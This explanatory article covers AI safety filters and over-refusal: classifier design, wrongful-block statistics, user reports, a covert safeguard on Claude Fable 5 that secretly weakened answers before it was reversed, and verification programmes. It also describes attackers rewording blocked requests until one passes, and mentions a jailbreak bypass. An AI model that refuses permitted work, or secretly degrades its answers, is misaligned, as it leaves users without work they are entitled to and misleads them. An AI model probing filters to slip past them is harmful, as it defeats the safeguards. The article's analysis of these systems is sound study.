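# User reports as a data source for recalibrating over-strict safety filters

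## How a safety filter decides to block, and when a block is wrong

A safety filter is an automated system, separate from the main AI model, that checks users' requests and the model's answers and can stop an exchange it rates as dangerous. AI companies use such filters mainly to prevent their models from helping with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. The filters also stop harmless work, such as a student's biology question or a programmer's debugging session. Companies therefore invite users to report blocks that seem mistaken, and use the reports to recalibrate the filter so that it stops less harmless work without letting more dangerous work through. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for the company's most capable public models, tells users that reports of incorrect blocks "help us narrow and improve these safeguards".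 What a report can contribute depends on what counts as an incorrect block, which in turn depends on how the filter works.

### From request to outcome

The core of a filter is a classifier, a trained model that gives each request a risk score. The company picks a threshold, and the filter acts on any score above it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described how Anthropic builds one. The team first wrote a constitution, a set of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. The example rules for chemical weapons permitted explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then produced sample requests and answers, both permitted and restricted. The team added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help), and trained the classifiers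 on the result. One classifier scored the incoming request. Another scored the answer as the main model produced it, estimating after each word or word-fragment whether the complete answer would be harmful. When that score passed the threshold, the system cut the answer off.

Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so newer filters work in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that starts with a check requiring very little compute, a linear formula applied to the main model's internal activity. In a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, this check passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that uses more compute. The system then took a weighted average of the two scores, and 0.05% of requests ended above the threshold. OpenAI also uses two stages. According to its *GPT-6 Astra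 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, then a second model trained for safety reasoning classifies the response using a written list of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category.

Anthropic's safety filters check everything the model reads, including web search results, files and stored memory, so text from these sources can trigger a block even when the user has typed nothing related to it.

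A flagged request may simply be refused. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, describes a refusal as a response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". It can arrive before the answer starts or partway through. Alternatively, a less capable model may answer the request as a fallback. When Anthropic's filter stops requests on its Fable models, those about biology go to Opus 5 and those for offensive cybersecurity techniques go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no fallback. If an account shows a pattern of flagged requests, OpenAI may review it, move it to stricter settings, or suspend or ban it. The company concedes that this is "a coarse tool" where the same work can serve defence and attack.

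A block by the filter is different from a refusal by the main model, which is separately trained to decline dangerous requests and does so in its own words. OpenAI trains the two layers separately so that they do not fail on the same requests, and it tests the model's refusals with the filter switched off. In that test, GPT-6 Astra handled 97.8% of harmless biology prompts without over-refusing. The two kinds of refusal can feel the same to a user, but the company has to fix them differently, because changing the filter's threshold will not help with a request that the model itself declines.

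### Error rates and the base rate

Each decision by a filter has one of four results. It can block a forbidden request (a true positive, TP) or let one through (a false negative, FN, or miss). It can allow a permitted request (a true negative, TN) or block one (a false positive, FP, or wrongful block). Three ratios follow:

- True-positive rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of forbidden requests that the filter blocks.
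- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of permitted requests that it blocks. For a safety filter this is the wrongful-block rate.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of blocks that are correct.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test suite for language models that watch for misbehaviour, scores monitors on both the miss rate, FN / (TP + FN), and the false-positive rate, because a monitor can improve either one by worsening the other. Working out how many blocks are mistaken also requires the base rate, the share of all requests that are forbidden.

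A hypothetical filter checks 10,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are forbidden. It blocks 95% of the forbidden requests, or 950, and 0.1% of the permitted ones, or about 10,000. About 91% of its roughly 10,950 daily blocks are therefore wrong. Permitted requests outnumber forbidden ones by about ten thousand to one, so even a 0.1% error rate on them produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones. For at least half of its blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block no more than about one permitted request in 10,500.

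With b for the base rate, the general formula is:

Precision = (b × true-positive rate) / (b × true-positive rate + (1 − b) × false-positive rate)

People who hear "95% caught, 0.1% false alarms" tend to assume that most alarms are real. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict misconduct before it happens, corrects for it by reporting precision at a base rate of 8%. About 99% of the invented filter's blocks would be correct at that rate, but only about 9% are correct at its actual base rate of one in ten thousand.

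OpenAI reported that the filter on its GPT-5.6 models caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in deliberately difficult test sets. Those are true-positive rates, so they don't show how often a block in daily use is mistaken. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured includes all flagged requests, whether rightly or wrongly flagged, so wrongful blocks can make up at most 0.05% of that traffic. That figure also suggests that the invented filter's flag rate, about 0.11% of requests, is of a realistic order of magnitude.

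A filter's false-positive rate also depends on the traffic it screens. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set the thresholds of several monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a similar pool from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both pools had been cleaned the same way, but they differed in their users and languages, among other things. A company that calibrates a filter on one kind of traffic should expect a different wrongful-block rate when its customers change.

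### Moving the threshold

With a given classifier, the company can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. Suppose the invented filter had two other settings (the numbers are again made up, but the pattern is typical):

| Threshold | Forbidden requests caught | Misses | Wrongful blocks | Wrongful share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 990 | 10 | about 50,000 | 98% |
| As above | 950 | 50 | about 10,000 | 91% |
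| Higher | 800 | 200 | about 2,000 | 71% |

Lowering the threshold from the highest setting to the middle one catches 150 more forbidden requests a day but wrongly blocks about 8,000 more requests, or about 53 for each extra catch. Lowering it another step catches only 40 more and wrongly blocks about 40,000 more, or about 1,000 for each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed request could cause. A company might reasonably accept 1,000 wrongful blocks to stop one request for help with a pandemic pathogen, but not to stop one for a simple piece of malware.

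Real products show the same trade-off. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures mix the two layers, because SecureBio also counted answers in which the model avoided the substance of the question as refusals.

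A better classifier can reduce both wrongful blocks and misses. Cunningham and colleagues found that their final system refused 0.050% of live traffic, down from 0.073% with an earlier design, and that serious breaches by hired attackers fell from about 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts. The two systems guarded different Claude models, however. A count of wrongful blocks can justify raising the threshold, but that causes more misses. Detailed examples can help the classifier tell harmless cases from harmful ones, so a company would want those too.

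### The safety margin

Some wrongful blocks are deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests it knows are likely benign, a zone it calls the safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Safety filters may deliberately block some harmless requests as a safety margin, for two reasons. First, classifiers make mistakes, and the margin leaves room for some of them before anything dangerous gets through. Second, a weak jailbreak that shifts the effective boundary slightly gives the attacker access to requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic said that a bypass Amazon researchers found in June 2026 was of this kind and exposed only routine defensive work. The company still trained a new classifier that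 blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the change would flag more benign requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with nearly all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. An August update then cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. OpenAI has taken a similar approach to cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) warned before release that the safeguards would "create more friction than we ultimately intend".

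The company may learn nothing new from an accurate report of a block inside the margin, except perhaps how many people the margin affects and what they were trying to do.

### Error against the policy, or disagreement with it

A block is wrongful if the filter's written policy allows the request, regardless of the user's intentions. Anthropic similarly describes false positives as cases where a classifier fires on "out-of-scope" content.

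Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that label versions of software, can trigger its filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because they resemble coded messages. Such a block is clearly wrong, since no reading of a weapons policy forbids a commit hash. A block in the safety margin is also wrong, even though the company foresaw it, because the policy allows the request.

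A virologist at a vaccine laboratory may accurately report that a filter blocked legitimate work, even though the filter did what its policy requires. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic treats these subjects as dual-use, meaning that the same content can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Retraining the classifier to follow that policy more closely would not help. The remedies are a different policy or verified access, which gives looser settings to users whose identity and work the company has checked. Some policies address concerns other than danger. For example, one of Anthropic's filter categories covers help with developing competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict.

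Whether a block counts as wrong depends on which standard the reviewer applies. When Anthropic blocked nearly all biology at launch, a question about a lab result arguably fell under the rule then in force. The company still called such blocks false positives because it judged them against what it ultimately wanted to stop, and part of its later fix was to rewrite the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses. A company could also lower its wrongful-block rate without changing the filter by adopting a stricter policy. Users would have trouble detecting this because the notice they get may name only a broad category.

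### From synthetic tests to real complaints

Researchers first studied excessive caution with artificial prompts. XSTest had 250 handwritten questions that sounded dangerous but were safe. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found that newer models such as Llama-3-70b answered nearly all of them properly, and built a much larger replacement, *OR-Bench*. They had one language model write harmful prompts and rewrite each into several harmless ones that still looked suspicious. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, plus about 1,000 especially hard ones, on which the team tested 25 models. Models that rejected more of the harmful prompts also tended to reject more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.878.

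*OR-Bench* established the trade-off across a generation of models, but it is a weak guide to filters in use today. It scored the answers of main models, most of which have since been replaced. Other models voted on its labels, and in a check on 100 prompts they marked 16% of the harmful ones as safe. A model also wrote the prompts to look suspicious, so they may not resemble what people ask and are unlikely to include something like a commit hash.

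Fixed tests can also become too easy to show progress, which is why OpenAI now measures its models on difficult conversations representative of real use. It adds that error rates on these conversations do not describe average traffic. Sampling ordinary traffic at random avoids that problem but finds few wrongful blocks, since the invented filter would wrongly block an average of one in 1,000 permitted requests. User reports come from requests that the filter has already blocked, on work that someone needed done.

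## How users report a wrongful block

A user can report a wrongful block only after noticing it. An outright refusal is hard to miss, but when the system falls back to a weaker model, the user still gets an answer. A user who doesn't know about the switch may just conclude that the product is poor.

Products differ in how clearly they announce a block. In Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps, a notice appears when a request falls back, and a label shows which model answered. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation. Developers who call the model through the API get no fallback unless they set one up. They receive a response with the status code 200, which normally means success,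 and have to check the stop reason to see that the filter blocked the request. If a program ignores the stop reason, its users may never find out why the answer is missing.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users of its coding tool Codex, explains that the company reroutes suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. When the guide was written, only a test version of the command-line tool showed a notice about the rerouting, and OpenAI promised to add the notice to the other versions within days.

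### The hidden safeguard on Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic went further and deliberately hid a safeguard. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, had visible filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. The hidden safeguard covered the development of frontier AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the description of this safeguard from the model's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its safety testing. According to the card, users would get no fallback and no notice. Anthropic would instead weaken Fable 5's own answers by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity with "steering vectors", or lightly retraining a small part of the model.

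Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quoted this estimate from the original card. The corresponding passage in the revised card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), no longer includes an estimate. The 0.03% forecast included both correct and wrongful actions by the safeguard, so it is not a wrongful-block rate.

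Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. The secrecy also made it harder to measure models. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting the full model or a lesser version under the same name.

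Anthropic reversed the policy almost immediately. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, by frb1, reproduces the full 11 June statement from ClaudeDevs, the company's developer account on X. Anthropic said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and API users would get a reason for each refusal. It apologised and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff".

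Anthropic also explained why it had chosen a hidden safeguard. Attackers can probe a visible filter by rewording a request that falls back until a version gets through. A visible filter therefore has to catch the rewordings too, which makes it broader and slower to build. With a hidden safeguard, attackers can't tell which attempts have failed, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and launch quickly "with very few false positives". The company warned that the visible version would produce more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

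The argument is plausible, but users could not check the claim about false positives or report errors, because nobody outside the company knew when the safeguard had acted. An audit sample could have tested the claim. A hidden error may also do more damage than a visible one, since a user who sees a fallback can rephrase the request or go elsewhere, while a user who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may rely on it. Once users know that a company secretly weakens some answers, they may suspect this whenever they get a bad answer and report blocks that never happened.

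Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the switch caused more wrongful blocks. A rise in reports would not prove that it did, because users previously could not report these blocks. On 12 June, US export controls also led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone, and the model came back on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. Extra complaints in July could have come from either the switch or the stricter classifier.

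### What each channel delivers

The ClaudeDevs statement listed three ways for users to report a mistake: a thumbs-down on the fallback in the Claude.ai or Cowork apps, the /feedback command in the coding tool Claude Code, and an appeal form for API requests. Users also file public bug reports and complain on social media.

A thumbs-down sends Anthropic the entire conversation, along with any custom styles and preferences. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the report leaves out raw content from connectors, which link Claude to services such as Google Drive, unless that content was copied into the conversation. The filter does check connector content, so if a line in a Drive document triggered the block, the report may well omit that line.

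Anthropic also removes the user's ID from the feedback before using it, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects privacy, but reviewers can't check the account's history for signs of who the user is. They may also be unable to tell whether 50 similar reports came from 50 people or from one, which would make it harder to count affected users and detect abuse of the reporting system. There is also no obvious way to reply to the user, so a thumbs-down doesn't work as an appeal.

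The /feedback command sends the full conversation history, including code, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. A coding agent spends much of its time reading files and running commands, so this history is more likely than a chat to contain the text that set off the filter, which probably makes the command the best channel for diagnosis. However, any organisation can disable it, and it is off by default for customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS, so Anthropic gets no such reports from those customers unless they turn it on. OpenAI also asks Codex users to report mistaken rerouting through a /feedback command.

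Claude Code also shows a short survey about how the session is going. It records only a rating, unless the user separately agrees to share the transcript. A poor rating could reflect a wrongful block, a bug or a slow answer, so it does little to help find filter errors.

It is less clear how users can report a wrongly blocked API request. ClaudeDevs linked to an Anthropic help page that mostly covers action against whole accounts. The owner of a banned account can log in and fill out a form, members of a suspended organisation can request a review, and anyone who has received a warning can email the details with their account information. These are proper appeals, since they concern a particular decision and call for an answer, but the page does not describe a form for disputing a single blocked request.

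A developer who contacts the company can supply facts that a report button doesn't collect, such as what the product is for and the category given for the refusal. APIs also commonly attach an identifier to each request. If the developer quotes it and the company still has the request on file, the company can find the exact request without the developer sending a customer's text. However, the developer may not know what the customer was trying to do.

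Public issue trackers show what users were trying to do, but often not the exact text that was blocked. Claude Code's tracker is on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, and users can also open an issue there with the /feedback command. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists several issues from the days after the launch. One user could not get help editing a résumé for a job as an application security architect. Another asked Anthropic to allow Fable 5 for software that manages non-research laboratories. Other users can add similar cases underneath, which may help Anthropic see a pattern. But people are unlikely to post confidential code or a medical question in full, and without the exact text, Anthropic may be unable to reproduce the block.

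Complaints on social media contain even less detail. Under the ClaudeDevs statement, one user asked Anthropic to stop Fable 5 from failing on "its own suggestion to perform a /security-review", which staff could test by running the command. Another wrote that they could "barely get through a convo with fable without it running away", without naming a prompt or command that staff could try. Social media is more useful for disputes about policy. Public criticism ended the hidden safeguard, which the ordinary reporting channels would have been unlikely to do because they depend on users noticing individual blocks.

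### Why users often can't tell what caused a block

Even with a clear notice, users may not know what caused a block. In *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a journalist describes asking Fable 5 how misinformation about cancer spreads online. The app switched to Opus 4.8, with a notice that Fable 5's safety measures flag "most cybersecurity or biology topics". The notice covers two subjects, so it does not show which classifier was triggered, though the journalist could guess that the word "cancer" was responsible. API users get a category with the refusal, which narrows down the cause somewhat.

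It is much harder for users to guess what caused a block when the cause is something they didn't type, such as a line in a file or a search result. For example, a user might ask Claude to summarise a folder of meeting notes, one of which contains part of a malware analysis that a colleague pasted in. The user then reports that Claude would not summarise some meeting notes, which is true but directs attention to the request when the problem is in the file.

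Several reports from one conversation may describe a single error. If a user switches back to Fable 5 after a fallback, the original request is still in the conversation and may set off the filter again. Anthropic advises users to edit the earlier message before retrying.

In Codex, the cause might even lie outside the conversation. OpenAI said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases, which implies that a user's earlier activity could affect how the system treated a later, harmless request. Then even a complete transcript of the later session would not show why the request was rerouted.

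Users are usually reliable about what they were trying to do, but much less reliable about what set off the filter. The company has to identify the trigger itself, for instance from stored classifier scores or by running the filter on separate parts of the conversation.

### What a thumbs-down means

A report is also useless if the company can't tell what the user meant by it. ChatGPT used to display a warning that a message might violate OpenAI's policies, followed by the question "Did we get it wrong?" and a request to give the response a thumbs-down. In *Content usage guideline violation*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum from the period of GPT-4o and o1-preview, people tried to work out what the thumbs-down button meant.

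One participant answered that a thumbs-down marks the warning as a false positive, which is the most natural reading of the question. Others worried that clicking it on a good answer would confirm the warning, because a thumbs-down normally means "bad response". Several asked ChatGPT. One of them got advice to use the thumbs-down if the warning was mistaken, and three others got the opposite advice. One user concluded that the "mistake" must be the response, not the warning, and proposed new wording that would have made the confusion worse. Another had stopped responding to the warnings.

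A simple calculation shows how much damage such confusion can do. Let t be the share of clicking users who think the warning was wrong, and m the share who read the button backwards. If misreading is equally common in both groups, the share of clicks that are thumbs-down is:

Observed share = t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × m

Suppose 1,000 users click. Of these, 800 think the warning was wrong and 200 think it was right, and 30% of each group misread the button. The company receives 620 thumbs-down (560 from the first group and 60 from the second) and 380 thumbs-up. It would conclude that 62% of users disagreed with the warning, when the true figure is 80%. If half of each group misread the button, 50% of the clicks would be thumbs-down whatever users thought of the warning, so the company would learn nothing from them.

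If the company knew m, for example from a small survey, it could work backwards to the true share, but it could not correct the individual clicks. Of the 380 thumbs-up in this example, 240 come from people who thought the warning was wrong. If the company treated those clicks as confirmation and trained its classifier on them, the classifier would learn to repeat its mistakes. One forum user suspected that such training had made the warnings so frequent, but offered no evidence, and the thread contains no information about how OpenAI used the clicks. The thread is also no guide to how common the misreading was, because people who understood the button had little reason to post.

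Anthropic's thumbs-down on a fallback answer has a similar weakness. Opus writes that answer, so a click could mean that the block was wrong, that Opus answered badly, or both. A forum user suggested fixing this in ChatGPT by adding a separate thumbs-down for the warning. A button labelled "This block was a mistake" next to the notice would be clearer still.

### Retention and consent

A company can study wrongful blocks without any reports if it keeps the blocked requests and is allowed to look at them. How long it keeps them depends on the customer and the model. Anthropic's current terms for the main cases are as follows:

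| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Consumer chats that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Claude Code sessions of consumers who decline training | 30 days |
| Standard business data in Claude Code | 30 days |
| Organisations with zero data retention, most models | Not stored |
| The same organisations, Fable 5 and other Mythos-class models | 30 days |
| Consumer chats flagged as violating the usage policy | Up to 2 years for the text, up to 7 for classifier scores |
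| Feedback by thumbs button or /feedback | 5 years |

Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* is the main source for the consumer retention periods. Under these periods, the company may still have a classifier score years after deleting the text it was based on, but the score alone can't show whether a block was wrong.

Reports matter most for organisations with zero data retention. On most models, when the filter wrongly blocks a request from one of these organisations, Anthropic has no stored text to examine, so a volunteered report may be its only evidence of what happened. If the organisation uses Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, the /feedback command is also off by default, so Anthropic may learn nothing about the block.

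Fable 5 is an exception because, since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept all prompts and outputs for Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention elsewhere. The main reason, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. At the launch, Anthropic also said the data would help it "identify and reduce false positives" and promised not to train new Claude models on it.

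In principle this lets the company check Fable 5's blocks without waiting for anyone to complain. By default, however, no employee can read the conversations, and only a small group of approved reviewers can open them, for example when an automated system has flagged possible harm. The system logs each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days except in what it calls rare cases, such as content flagged by its automated systems. Fable 5's filters triggered in up to 5% of sessions at launch, which is too often to count as rare, so an ordinary fallback probably does not extend the period. If nobody examined a block in that time, a report would again be the only surviving record of it.

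Anthropic normally keeps a consumer's Claude Code sessions for 30 days if they have declined training. If the same person reports a block, Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for five years, and it says it may use thumbs feedback to train its models. Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team, even if the user has declined training. But a report can include a lot of private material unrelated to the block.

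Some users find these rules hard to follow. The blogger behind Key Discussions had opted out of training, then saw a feedback prompt in Claude Code and wondered what answering it would permit. If the prompt was the session survey, Anthropic stores only the rating and rules out training on the responses, including any transcript the user agrees to share. But the blogger had found the terms for the thumbs button, which are much broader.

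People with confidential work, such as security consultants with client code and doctors with patient records, have the most reason not to report a block, and they work in some of the fields that the filters block most often. Anthropic could let users send only the blocked message and the notice. More of them might then report, but the company would not receive the files and earlier messages that it may need to find the cause.

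## Sorting reports into faults, misclassifications and requests for access

A report shows only that someone objected to a block. Before the company can use the report, a reviewer has to judge whether the policy allowed the blocked text and label it accordingly. Anthropic and OpenAI explain on their help pages how to complain, but not how their reviewers make that judgment, so their procedures may differ from one inferred from the task.

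### From report to label

Reviewers first remove duplicates, since one error can produce several reports. They can merge reports that share a request identifier, then group those with nearly identical text. The size of each group helps the company decide what to fix first, but each group should produce only one label, or a few persistent users could dominate the training data.

Next, the reviewer recovers what the filter checked, including any files and search results. OpenAI asks approved security users who report an unexpected block for the exact error message, the model name, the request ID, and the time and time zone. It also tells them to leave out secrets and the targets of any attack. If the company still has the request on file, staff can rerun the version of the classifier that blocked it, removing one part of the conversation at a time. For example, if a conversation scores 0.91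 with an attached log file and 0.12 without it, and the threshold is 0.80, something in the log file triggered the block.

If the company has deleted the text, the reviewer should mark the case as unresolved. Counting it as a correct block would inflate the filter's measured accuracy, and labeling it from the user's description would be a guess.

Sometimes a block has nothing to do with the user's request, so the report contains no text to label. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company may temporarily cut off API customers whose traffic looks suspicious. If a customer has not given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation. One user of the customer's app can then lose access because of what another user typed.

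The reviewer should judge the recovered text against the written policy before reading the user's explanation. Anyone can claim to be a nurse, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Afterwards, the explanation may reveal that a rule is hurting people the company had not considered. Anthropic forbids any request with a stated malicious purpose, even from verified security professionals, but stating a good purpose does not make restricted work permissible.

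Finally, the reviewer records the label, the rule behind it, and how confident they are in it. High-confidence labels can go into training data, while uncertain ones need a second reviewer.

### How far reviewers agree

Two careful reviewers will sometimes choose different labels. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

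κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 reported blocks. Each calls 800 of them wrongful, and they give the same answer on 800. Chance alone would produce agreement on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Of the 200 blocks that the first reviewer considers correct, the second considers only 100 correct. Mistakes on these cases are the most dangerous, because a classifier trained on them could learn to let forbidden requests through.

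If reviewers keep disagreeing about whether a demonstration of a security flaw counts as an attack, the cause is probably an ambiguous rule rather than a careless reviewer, and rewriting the rule would help more than adding a third vote. The company should keep the individual votes as well as the majority's decision so that it can spot these patterns.

A language model can sort the reports first when there are too many for people to read, but it may label forbidden requests as permitted. In one check, the models that labelled the *OR-Bench* test set made this error on 16% of the harmful prompts. At that rate, a model sorting 1,000 reports, 200 of them about correct blocks, would mislabel 32 forbidden requests. The real figure could be quite different, since those models date from 2024.

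A model reviewer may also repeat the classifier's mistakes. If a similar model wrote the classifier's training data from the same constitution, the reviewer and the classifier may misread a rule in the same way, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the block was correct. A cautious company could let the model close clear cases in low-risk subjects and have people review uncertain cases and any case where the model would overturn a weapons-related block. People would also need to recheck a random sample of the cases the model closed to estimate how often it was wrong.

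### Four outcomes

Some reports come from people whom the filter rightly stopped. The rest have four possible outcomes, each with its own remedy:

| Outcome | What the reviewer finds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | The classifier's score did not justify the block | Repair the software |
| Misclassification | The score was above the threshold, but the policy allows the request | Correct the training data and retrain |
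| Correct application of a disputed rule | The policy forbids the request, and the user argues that it should not | Review the policy |
| Dual-use request from a legitimate person | The policy forbids the request for the general public, but this user has a genuine need | Offer verified access and leave the general filter unchanged |

A complaint from November 2026 could be a fault, a misclassification or a request for access. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix. The engineer told it to go ahead, but a safeguard stopped the work. The post does not include the blocked text, so the cause is unknown.

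Suppose the logs show that the classifier gave the fix a low score, but the surrounding software confused it with another request's score. Engineers at Anthropic would need to repair that software. Retraining the classifier would not help, because its score was correct.

Suppose instead that the score was above the threshold and the recovered text contains only the fix. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says users can review code and patch known issues without special approval, so the block was wrongful. The fix and the code around it would become a training example of permitted work. But if the fix fell within the safety margin, the company might tolerate the block.

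The text might also show that Claude had begun to attack the product to prove that the flaw was real. Anthropic lists validating exploits, which means testing whether an attack works, among the tasks that may require approval. The classifier would then have applied the rule correctly, and the engineer's objection is to the rule itself, because the engineer argues in the post that people should not need approval to protect their own service. Policy staff could consider letting everyone test flaws in code that is open in the session. If a reviewer filed the case as a misclassification, retraining would make the classifier follow the policy less accurately.

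Policy staff might well keep the rule, because having a copy of some code does not prove that a person owns the product. The engineer would then need verified access. In the post, the engineer also wanted to adapt published attack code to see whether it worked against their services. That request fits the fourth outcome even better, because an intruder would ask for the same thing. The engineer could also apply for access while policy staff reconsider the rule, so one report can have two remedies at once.

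### Why no threshold serves both senders

Retraining can teach a classifier to separate texts that differ, but two people can send the same text with different aims. Anthropic gives examples from medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that sees only the text gives both senders the same score, so any threshold blocks both or neither.

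Suppose 1,000 people ask for help writing an attack on the same known flaw, and 990 of them are defenders while 10 are intruders. Blocking the request turns away 990 legitimate users, and allowing it helps 10 intruders. Let q be the intruders' share, H the average harm from helping one intruder, and C the average cost of blocking one defender. Blocking does less damage overall when:

q × H > (1 − q) × C

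Here the probability that a requester is an intruder (q) is 1%, so blocking is the better choice if the harm from helping an intruder (H) is more than 99 times the harm from blocking a defender (C). Reports can improve the company's estimate of C, because users describe how a block harmed them. They contain much less information about q or H, since intruders have no reason to be honest about their plans.

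Verified access adds information from outside the text. Suppose 700 of the defenders and one intruder pass the checks and get the looser settings. The general filter still blocks the other 290 defenders and nine intruders. Intruders are now 3% of the people it blocks, so blocking is justified if helping an intruder does more than about 32 times as much harm as blocking a defender. The case for a strict general filter therefore gets stronger as legitimate users move to verified access. The remaining 290 defenders may keep reporting blocks that retraining cannot fix.

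Anthropic's rules make this distinction. The July 2026 version of its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided restricted work into "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, which stayed blocked for everyone, and "high risk dual use", such as exploiting vulnerabilities, which was available to defenders who passed verification. When the company retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, it deliberately kept professional dual-use biology behind the filter.

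### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". The programme began with a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced this with three tiers, which also include the more capable Mythos models. In early December the tiers were as follows:

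| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
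| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

Individual applicants need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying for an organisation also provides its legal name, address and registration number. Red-team applicants must supply evidence of their work, such as an accreditation or the testers' professional certificates. Organisations must also confirm that they use security controls such as multi-factor login, presumably because a stolen account would give an intruder the looser settings.

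Approval is narrow. Anthropic told a customer in a September email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that it had adjusted the safeguards on the named accounts for the uses the customer had described. Approval for one organisation does not carry over to another, and on most products an administrator has to switch the access on. Working for clients requires a separate approval. Extortion is forbidden in every tier, as are denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working.

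Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Some filters still apply to members, so LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) overstates what they gain when it describes the programme as a trade of closer surveillance for models without their filters.

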